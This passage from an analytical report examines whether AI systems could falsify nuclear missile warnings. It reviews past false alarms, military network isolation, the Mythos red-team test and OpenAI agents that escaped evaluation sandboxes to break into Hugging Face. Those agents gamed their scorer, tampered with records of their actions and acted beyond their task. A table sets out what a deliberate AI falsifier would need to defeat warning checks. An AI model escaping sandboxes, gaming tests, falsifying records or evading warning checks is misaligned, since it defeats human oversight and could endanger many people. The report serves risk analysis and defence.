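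GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts the incident below that level. Either way, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which brings in the president.

After these faults, NORAD built a separate test centre to keep tests away from live warnings, at a cost GAO put at $16 million. Engineers changed the format of the line-testing messages so that they could not turn into an attack warning, and added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data NORAD had put in. NORAD also got a display of what it was sending to other command posts. Before that, its staff could not see the false numbers that alarmed SAC.

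Hart and Goldwater report that, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data taken directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A Pentagon document published by the National Security Archive describes "Voice Tell", a secure telephone connection that let command centres override false computer warnings.

The two investigations disagreed about the underlying cause. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow purchasing rules for leaving NORAD with obsolete computers. GAO found no link between those rules and the false warnings. It criticised divided management and an order requiring NORAD to use standard military computers unsuited to its work. In 1985 GAO reported that false events "have not stopped".

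Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since a foreign government can react badly to a false alarm even when no one in the country that had it wants to launch. Brown told Carter that the situation was very serious, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action, because people would check what the computers showed.

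Sagan was less confident and argued that the alarms could have gone much worse during a political crisis or at the same time as Soviet missile tests. The launches from the Kurils came less than three months before the chip failed, so such a coincidence was plausible.

### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported a small salvo of missiles, usually given as five, from the United States. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered a false detection by an infrared satellite. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre near Moscow, later said he broke protocol by refusing to pass the warning on as real, according to the Arms Control Association.

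Soviet forces are not known to have reacted. Petrov had to decide within minutes, before ground radars could confirm or refute the launch. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he distrusted the warning system because it was so new. The radars later detected nothing, which confirmed his judgement.

How much depended on Petrov is disputed. The story rests largely on his own later interviews, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and recommend a launch. They might have been readier to believe it in 1983 than in other years. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials then feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. Relations were also at a low point because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September.

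### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews detected it and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. His nuclear briefcase was activated, and he said the next day that he had used it for the first time. The rocket came down near Svalbard after a little over 20 minutes. By then, the Russians had seen from its path that it was moving away from their territory.

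Some analysts regard this as the closest any country has come to a nuclear launch since the Cold War. Others suspect that Yeltsin used the episode for political purposes and doubt that he was close to deciding to fire. One rocket in a calm period was weak evidence of an American attack. Still, this warning went further up the chain of command than any of the American ones, even though the radars were working and the information that would have explained the rocket was already in Moscow.

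### The Hawaii alert, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "This is not a drill". The state's emergency agency had been holding an unannounced exercise at a change of shift. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telephones, found that a supervisor had played a recorded message containing both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". The employee who sent the alert said he had believed the attack was real.

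Within minutes of Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, US Pacific Command confirmed to state officials that the military had detected no launch. The state's emergency management agency posted a denial on social media, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. It had no correction ready, and one person had been able to issue the alert alone. The state then began to require two people to issue an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance.

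The 2018 Hawaii alert lasted almost exactly as long as the 1971 emergency broadcast. In both cases someone knew within minutes that the warning was false, and most of the delay was in telling the public through a channel people would believe.

### What a deliberate falsifier would change

An AI system that got into a warning network could falsify warnings deliberately rather than at random. For each of the six cases, the table lists what exposed the error and what a falsifier would have needed in order to keep the warning believable for longer.

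| Case | What exposed the error | What a falsifier would also have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency broadcast, 1971 | A check outside the message itself | A false answer to anyone who checked |
| NORAD test data, 1979 | Direct sensor data showed no missiles | False satellite and radar data on the direct lines |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | No sensor detections, erratic numbers, displays that disagreed | The same as in 1979, with steady numbers at every command post |
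| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Few missiles, a new system, later no radar tracks | A larger attack and matching radar tracks |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The rocket moved away from Russia | A false track towards Russia |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Pacific Command had detected no launch | False data at Pacific Command, or an impostor answering for it |

A capable intruder could fairly easily remove two of the three clues from June 1980, the erratic numbers and the disagreement between command posts, by using software that sent the same plausible attack to every screen. Petrov's reasoning would also fail if someone faking an attack showed more missiles. Hart and Goldwater published their three clues in 1980, so anyone designing a false attack can read what to avoid.

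The November 1979 incident is the closest to a deliberate deception, because engineers had designed the simulated attack to look real. NORAD's staff believed it for about a minute and aircraft took off, but comparison with the sensor data showed that it was false. Someone faking an attack who also tried to make it match the sensor data could not have practised on the officers checking for a mismatch.

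An intruder that controlled every display would still not control the voice checks with the sensor sites, unless it could also interfere with the telephone lines or imitate an operator. It also could not make a warhead land, so the lack of an impact would show that the warning was false, but this helps only if leaders wait for the predicted impact time before responding.

An intruder could also time a false warning for a crisis, whereas a faulty chip produces one at random times. All the American missile warnings described here came outside a direct military confrontation, so officers had good reason to doubt a surprise attack.

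The six cases are also weak evidence that the checks would work again. If each false warning had a one in five chance of leading to disaster, all six would still have ended safely about a quarter of the time. A deliberate deception would probably also be harder to catch than these accidents were.

Hart and Goldwater also doubted whether the controllers who handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack just after it. An intruder could exploit this without producing a convincing warning. Repeated false alarms might lead staff to distrust their screens, or commanders to switch off a system they needed, and a real warning might then come too late or be disbelieved.

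## How military networks are isolated and where isolation has failed

No intruder caused any of the false warnings from 1971 to 2018. To cause one deliberately, an AI system outside the armed forces would first have to get into an isolated military network. Armed forces use several kinds of separation at once, but each leaves some way in, usually because data, equipment or people have to cross it.

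### What each layer stops

The broadest separation is by classification. The US military runs different networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, so someone who breaks into an unclassified email account cannot use it to reach secret war plans. Separating networks does little to stop people who already have access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks.

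Classification is also a poor guide to the danger of a false message. Officials classify information by the harm its disclosure would do, which can differ from the harm of falsifying it. An airliner's position is not secret, but a false aircraft in the same radar data could lead an air force to launch fighters.

An air gap means that a protected network has no direct connection to the internet or to less protected networks. This is especially hard for an AI agent to get around because the most capable models generally run on large servers and send their commands over the internet. Anything an agent planted behind an air gap would have to work without further instructions, unless it could use a model already installed there. But people still have to bring in software updates, replace broken parts and plug in test equipment, and any of these can carry malicious code across the gap.

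Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, crossed an air gap. It also showed the operators normal readings while the machines were failing, which makes it a precedent for altering a display on an isolated network. This deception was easier than faking a missile attack, because few people double-check a display that shows nothing wrong. Lindsay takes the case as evidence that the United States and Israel were willing to sabotage nuclear facilities. He also mentions reports that Israel used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during a 2007 raid.

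Some data has to move constantly between networks of different classification. A cross-domain guard is a controlled device that lets only approved data pass between them. It may check a file's format and label, remove anything that could be a hidden program, or hold the file until a person reviews it. Some guards physically limit traffic to one direction. A guard can stop a malicious program disguised as a weather report, but it cannot verify that the data in a report is true, so an invented radar track in the approved format could pass.

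In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed rules for the US Air Force under which users may not read data above their clearance or write data to a lower level. These rules protect secrets, but they let data flow from a low level to a high one. In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed the reverse to protect data from corruption. Under his rules, a trusted program may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted program may not write to a more trusted level. A warning network needs both kinds of protection, but if its designers applied both sets of rules strictly, using the same levels for secrecy and trust, no data could move between levels. In practice they have to make exceptions, and guards control many of them.

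Encryption prevents someone tapping a cable or radio link from reading the data, and authentication lets the recipient detect any change made in transit. Neither protects against an intruder who controls the sending computer, because that computer will encrypt and authenticate false data just as it does real data.

Some military equipment is hard to attack because it is specialised or very old. Until 2019, a system for sending orders to US nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks and computers from the 1970s. Equipment like this has few connections, and few outsiders have handled it. But it breaks down, and spare parts and people who understand it become scarce. It may also keep few records that would reveal tampering. AI models could make obsolete code easier to understand, though an intruder would first have to obtain the code.

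All these layers depend on suppliers, because isolating a system does not remove a flaw that was already in the product when it arrived. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, which thousands of organisations installed because they trusted the source. Lindsay includes the development and purchasing of NC3 equipment in what defenders have to monitor.

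### A flash drive in 2008 and a circuit card in 2010

The best-known failure of isolation on US classified networks began in 2008, when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (Foreign Affairs, 2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious code on the drive. The code spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems, starting from a network run by US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, and the response to it a turning point in US cyber defence. The Pentagon banned flash drives for more than a year.

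The code's purpose was to send data to servers under foreign control, and Lynn did not report that it altered anything.

An equipment fault that cuts contact with nuclear weapons can look like an intrusion. On 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force found an equipment fault and no sign of an intrusion. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in The New York Times in 2017 that somebody had installed a circuit card incorrectly in an underground computer. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. No false order or warning went out, so the fault threatened the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Blair also worried about the "never" half, because the crews could not have seen whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles.

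Blair also said that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found an electronic back door into the Navy's radio network for sending launch orders to submarines, and that the Navy then changed how submarine crews verify orders. If he was right, an intruder might have been able to send a false order, though not necessarily with the codes needed to make crews believe it.

### What official reviews found

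In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical military computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. Pentagon red teams, which are authorised to try to break into the military's own systems to find weaknesses, were very successful even with tools that anyone could download.

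The board ranked attackers by ability. The weakest use known flaws, better ones find new flaws, and the strongest can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. Nobody had tested most US nuclear systems end to end against attacks by the strongest group. Lindsay notes that in the same year, the head of Strategic Command said he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack on nuclear command and control.

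AI most obviously helps attackers find new flaws. It probably helps less with planting one in a supplier's product, which may require money, front companies or a person inside the factory. An attacker without such resources may be unable to reach an air-gapped warning system.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) covered tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems the Pentagon was developing. In one test, two people got into a system in an hour and took full control in a day. Another programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. GAO also warned that removable media could give an attacker access to air-gapped systems.

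In some tests, scanning a system caused parts of it to shut down, so an AI agent that was only exploring could do damage by accident. In another test, software correctly detected the testers, but the operators ignored its warning light because it was always red. GAO did not name the weapons, so its findings can't be applied directly to NORAD or to nuclear command, but they make it harder to assume that the armed forces would notice an intruder.

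GAO found in a 2021 follow-up that the armed services had improved their testing but often failed to write security into their contracts. Three of the five programmes it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when the Pentagon awarded them, so suppliers had little obligation to build in protection.

Section 499 in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires a separate check, a yearly cyber assessment of nuclear command by the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command jointly. They know the system and can see classified evidence, but they aren't independent, because Strategic Command relies on the system they are assessing.

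The results are secret, but Congress has disclosed a little about the first assessment. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress Fears DoD Not Prepared For NC3 Cyber Attacks* (2020), lawmakers responded to the assessment by ordering the Pentagon to produce a schedule and a budget for acting on the findings. They also wanted a plan for defending nuclear command from cyberattack, a clear division of responsibilities and a strategy for deploying sensors and defensive teams. The request suggests that Congress was dissatisfied with existing arrangements, but it does not establish that anyone had found a way to forge a warning or an order.

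The Pentagon's testing office had mentioned another classified review in 2019, after which senior leaders gave the subject much more attention. Strategic Command would not comment on the findings when Breaking Defense asked.

### The breach of Cloud One

On 27 November 2026, Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force’s flagship Cloud One platform* revealed an intrusion into Cloud One, a system linked to NORAD's work. The Air Force began Cloud One in 2017 and uses it to run scores of applications on computing services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Some of these applications handle payroll and aircraft maintenance, and one tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

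Cloud One also hosts Cloud-Based Command and Control, which brings together air-defence radar and other data from across North America. The system can combine more than 750 radar feeds in a single display, according to The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*. The sectors that watch North American airspace for NORAD use it to track aircraft and decide how to respond.

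Reuters had five anonymous sources. One said the hackers used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage the platform's resources and permissions. The source said the intruders could, in theory, have checked the status of military aircraft or the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not find out whether they did, who they were or whether they took any data.

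The next account was much calmer. Associated Press (2026) quoted one person familiar with the incident, also anonymous, who considered it a minor nuisance.

| Question | Reuters' sources | Associated Press's source |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Staff discovered it in the month or so before the report, while upgrading the platform | Hackers got in early in 2026 |
| How serious was it? | "A big deal" | A minor nuisance |
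| What did it affect? | The control plane; the full extent was unknown | No mission-critical or classified system |
| What happened next? | Cyber Command came in to assess the damage, and work on the platform was disrupted | The Pentagon contained the threat, while White House bodies continued to investigate |

The two accounts are largely compatible, because hackers could have reached the control plane and then done little with it. If both are right about the dates, though, more than half a year may have passed before anyone noticed the intrusion.

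Reuters' sources also said the response caused disruption. The Air Force paused the transfer of administrative applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Applications already on the platform could keep running, but staff could not update them at a time when companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws.

Official statements left most questions about the breach unanswered. The Air Force declined to discuss specific networks. A Pentagon official told the news agency AFP that its systems were "safe, secure", without denying the breach, according to DNA India's *US Air Force Cloud One hacked, Pentagon says systems safe*. An American official confirmed the intrusion to NBC News but did not say when it began or what information the hackers could see, according to Teknofilo's *Intrusión en Cloud One, la nube de la Fuerza Aérea*. The Office of the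 Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, said no critical capabilities or classified systems had been disrupted, according to Fakti.bg.

Even if nothing was disrupted, someone could have looked around or copied data. The list includes no classified systems, but the radar application could be important without being classified. Still, access to the platform does not necessarily mean access to every application on it, and there is no public evidence that the hackers reached the radar data.

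By 4 December there was still no public finding about who the hackers were or what they had accessed. In DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, and Taylar Rajic, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the hackers probably had not needed AI. No official has confirmed that they used it. Chaillan criticised the slow detection and said the Air Force should notice such an intrusion within minutes. He isn't a neutral witness, because he left in 2021 and has since complained that the service failed to keep up with his security requirements, but the reported dates support his criticism of the slow detection.

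Rajic was more worried about suppliers, because risks "cascade" when the Air Force depends on several. Reports differ on when the main contractor last changed. Reuters says Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025, while DefenseScoop says the change came in May, under a $454.9 million contract. If the hackers arrived early in 2026, which company was running the platform at the time could depend on which report is right.

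Rajic also asked how well the Pentagon was protecting its classified systems if hackers could get into this one so easily. The question is fair, but Cloud One is weak evidence about the security of classified networks, which have separate connections and stricter controls. An intruder who is good at breaking into commercial cloud services may have no way to reach them.

If the intruders had reached the radar application and been able to add false aircraft, NORAD might have sent up fighters, whose pilots would have found nothing. A false cruise-missile attack would be more dangerous, because cruise missiles are small and fly low, so pilots who found none could be less sure that none were there. No public account places the software that processes ballistic-missile warnings on Cloud One, so the breach came closer to air defence than to the warnings on which a president might base a nuclear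 decision.

### Does newer equipment make intrusion easier?

Many US nuclear command systems date from the 1980s, before most military equipment had any connection to the internet. Replacing them removes some of the protection their age provided but adds protections the old equipment never had.

Supporters of modernisation have a good case. Lindsay points out that better authentication makes it easier to trust a message, and that combining data from more sensors can help staff tell a real attack from a false alarm. Modern networks can also record who changed what, and use other links if one fails. In 2020 Lieutenant General James Dawkins, then responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said that "simple updates to hardware" would not be enough, according to Breaking Defense. Old warning equipment also becomes less reliable as it wears out, which can cause false alarms.

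According to Lindsay, modernisation brings more complicated failures and a larger "attack surface", or more places where an intruder might get in. Putting hundreds of radar feeds on one display is convenient for an air-defence officer, but it also lets an intruder alter in one place data that used to be spread over more systems. The older air-defence systems were already less isolated than the ones that ran on floppy disks, however. NORAD's sectors had used networked computers for years, so modernisation there replaced one kind of network with another.

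Lindsay thinks defenders may have the advantage when protecting complex, valuable targets, because they can monitor the network and use counterintelligence. They have this advantage only if they actually monitor the network. Cloud One's leaders claimed in 2023 that they had stopped all of the roughly 10 million break-in attempts made each year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked*, but that figure can include only the attempts they detected. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the Air Force should prepare to keep working through a breach and recover quickly, but that it can't recover from an attack it doesn't know about.

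Connections between conventional and nuclear forces are a more serious concern than the age of the equipment. Dawkins described a "thin line" of dependable links that must work in the worst conditions. He said the new nuclear command system "must be linked" to a Pentagon project to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. He wanted exceptions where nuclear forces had different needs, but most of the details are classified.

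The air-defence application on Cloud One is moving in a similar direction. General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force programme responsible for it, said he had orders to extend it from local units to the headquarters that direct larger operations (DefenseScoop, 2024). He thought the speed of modern conflict was blurring the division between these levels and the strategic level above them. Such connections give commanders a fuller picture, but they could also let a false entry from a less protected system reach higher levels of command.

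How useful a connection is to someone faking an attack depends on what crosses it. A link that only sends reports out of a nuclear network gives an outsider little opportunity to alter a warning. A link that brings in sensor data is riskier, even with a guard on it, unless staff can compare that data with readings from sensors that do not use that link.

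## What AI systems have done in cyber tests and in real intrusions

An AI system outside the armed forces could threaten a warning network only if it could break into defended computers and tried to do so. By the end of 2026, there was good evidence that AI systems can break into some defended networks and sometimes do so without being told to. Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems connected to the internet, so it is less clear how far it applies to an isolated military network.

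### The Mythos test on classified US systems

The most alarming claim about ability came from US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 11 June 2026 he told a Senate hearing that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Anthropic, which developed Mythos, had kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Warner said he had heard about the break-ins from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing that developers should have to test advanced models before release, so a dramatic example suited his case.

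The Economist quoted Warner, and people on social media turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied that reading the words literally would be a mistake. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out such caveats. Joshi seems to have been inferring those conditions, so his correction is a reason for caution but doesn't establish what happened in the test.

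On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a calmer account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the exercise as a red-team test that the agencies ran on their own systems.

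A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an intruder in, and turning it into working access can take much longer than finding it, or fail. But the official did not say that Mythos never got in. Warner's "broke into" could be accurate for some systems over a longer period, or he may have simplified what Rudd told him. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Several facts that would settle how impressive the result was are not public:

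- Did Mythos work on live systems or on copies? A copy has no staff watching it.
- Did the testers supply the source code? Most outside attackers would not have it.
- How much did people help? The Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic staff were working inside the NSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Expert help may therefore have been close at hand, though the report is about offensive operations and does not place those staff in this test.
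- Where did the test begin? If the testers placed Mythos inside a classified network, they had already done what an air gap is supposed to prevent.

Nobody has named the systems either, so it is unclear whether "almost all" of them includes any that carry missile warnings. The test is fairly good evidence that classified systems contain flaws a capable model can find quickly, but very weak evidence that a model could reach those systems from outside.

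The result is relevant to nuclear command because of the kind of software involved. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) highlights old and custom-built systems, which are hard to modernise and in which AI can speed up the search for flaws. Much of NC3 consists of such systems.

### Simulated networks and attacks directed by people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published clearer results because it builds the target networks itself. In April 2026 it reported that an early version of Mythos had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, and no earlier model had completed all of them.

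The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. These omissions matter more if real defenders would react to failed attempts. An agent that succeeds three times in ten would have about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts if defenders never reacted. Its chance could be far below 30 per cent if the first clumsy attempt brought in a response team.

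Real attackers have been using AI models for some time. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers told its model Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test. Claude inspected the targets' systems and picked out the most valuable databases in a fraction of the time a human team would have needed. It also tested vulnerabilities. In November 2026 the FBI issued an urgent warning about a Chinese tool that automates much of an intrusion. Attackers had used it dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026).

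In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and received Claude's reports. Such attacks are good evidence that AI helps hostile groups work faster, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI system would attack anyone by itself.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The best evidence on that comes from an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which AI agents carried out without being instructed to. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from each other.

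Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for other agents, and then a way onto the internet.

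They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. OpenAI reported that they also copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They divided the work, and one agent issued around a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

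OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads to repairs, which also erase the messages |
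| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents are on the internet again and exchanging messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects agents that have taken control of part of its own research network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
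| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI did not tell the victim until about nine days after the break-in began, and by then the victim had noticed the intrusion on its own. The alert of 27 June is more troubling than the delay, because the monitoring worked and investigators correctly linked the activity to the test, but they did not think it serious enough to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the alert among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

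Nine days is a very long time in missile warning, where a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If an agent put a false launch report into a warning network, probably nobody would find the agent in time. The people reading the warning would have to recognise it as false without knowing there was an intruder.

### What the agents were after

Investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass their tests. OpenAI describes the intrusion mainly as cheating by agents that were looking for solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but expected the automated scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

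According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts show that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because it would help the other agents. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning. Since they already knew this, a clearer rule might not have stopped them. Fortune (2026) had suggested early on that the agents may not have considered the attack cheating. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

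At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied also showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful small-scale fakes. The agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the stated aim was to deceive people. This tampering is the closest any of the incidents came to altering a display. Faking a missile attack would be much harder, because the fake would have to pass far more checks.

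The agents' success at forging flags is weak evidence that AI could forge launch orders. The method for producing valid flags was easy to work out from public code online, whereas nuclear crews check an order against secret codes on sealed cards.

The investigation had limits. The three investigators, who did not accept payment, spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their published account. OpenAI asked them to focus on the week of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). They had so many messages to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out that they did not notice the model lying but were not confident that they would have caught it. The conclusions about motive also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

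Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That was her personal impression. The evidence in the report shows only that agents may break into a real company to achieve a trivial goal.

### Government websites and a run of visa applications

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case they collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In another case they found keys that software developers use to request government data, but gathered only public information. OpenAI warned the agencies, and the commission said nobody had accessed non-public information.

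Accounts of the second case differ. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places it at the Department of Education. Actualno's *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, a Bulgarian report based on the German newspaper Bild, names the Census Bureau. Both also mention a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website. The AI evaluator Transluce thought OpenAI's agents were responsible, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The department found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. The Los Angeles Times may have merged two incidents.

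The Australian case that became public the same month was more serious because an OpenAI model did get into government servers. It involved the portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

In an incident that looks minor but is closer to the subject of false messages, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website between May and August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy did not work, so the model went to the real site. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* reports that the department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were not compromised. Anthropic explained that its agents may look for another route when something blocks them, especially if the instructions are ambiguous.

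No person had decided to send those applications, and they reached a government through its proper channel. The agent had moved from a test into the real system, much as NORAD's simulated attack did in 1979. The consequences were trivial because a visa application doesn't commit anyone to anything and officials have time to ignore a bad one.

Models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also behaved this way. In May METR published a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes or gained extra permissions, and others had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. The total therefore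 includes much more than intrusions. It counts incidents that companies noticed and shared, so it can't be used to compare developers.

### Has an AI agent entered a military network?

By early December 2026, no AI agent was publicly known to have broken into a military network on its own initiative. Officials have not confirmed any use of AI in the Cloud One breach, and the Mythos test was authorised.

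One AI agent does seem to have worked inside a military network, because a person gave it access. On 29 October WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor from the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The system ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which is connected to the internet. The contractor shared login details so that the agent could write code and set up servers, and these gave it administrator privileges.

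The agent reportedly ran there for about two months before anyone identified it. According to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website with a known security flaw. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. Contractors generally have 72 hours to report such an incident, but WIRED's sources said Accenture did not initially tell the government.

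Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. It did not say who had investigated or make clear whether it was denying that the connection took place. The Pentagon declined to comment on its networks. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* went further than the other accounts by describing the leak of login details as confirmed.

The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) reports no indication that hackers had reached a classified system. But developers often test software on the unclassified NIPRNet before moving it to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and act maliciously after the move. An agent that writes such code would not need a connection to the classified network, because staff would move the code there. The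 danger depends on how carefully they review the code before moving it.

If WIRED's sources are right, the weak point was an authorised user, against whom isolation is little help.

### What developers do to limit the risk

Anthropic's main precaution with Mythos was to restrict who could use it, but such restrictions can keep a model from defenders as well as attackers. In April it gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations so they could repair their own systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend American civilian networks, was not among them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was, but it lost access during Anthropic's dispute with the government, according to a June New York Times report cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

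Restricting the most capable AI models may delay attackers only briefly. In June more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were objecting to new limits on the models, so they had reason to play down the danger. But OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Anthropic and OpenAI can't control how people use those models.

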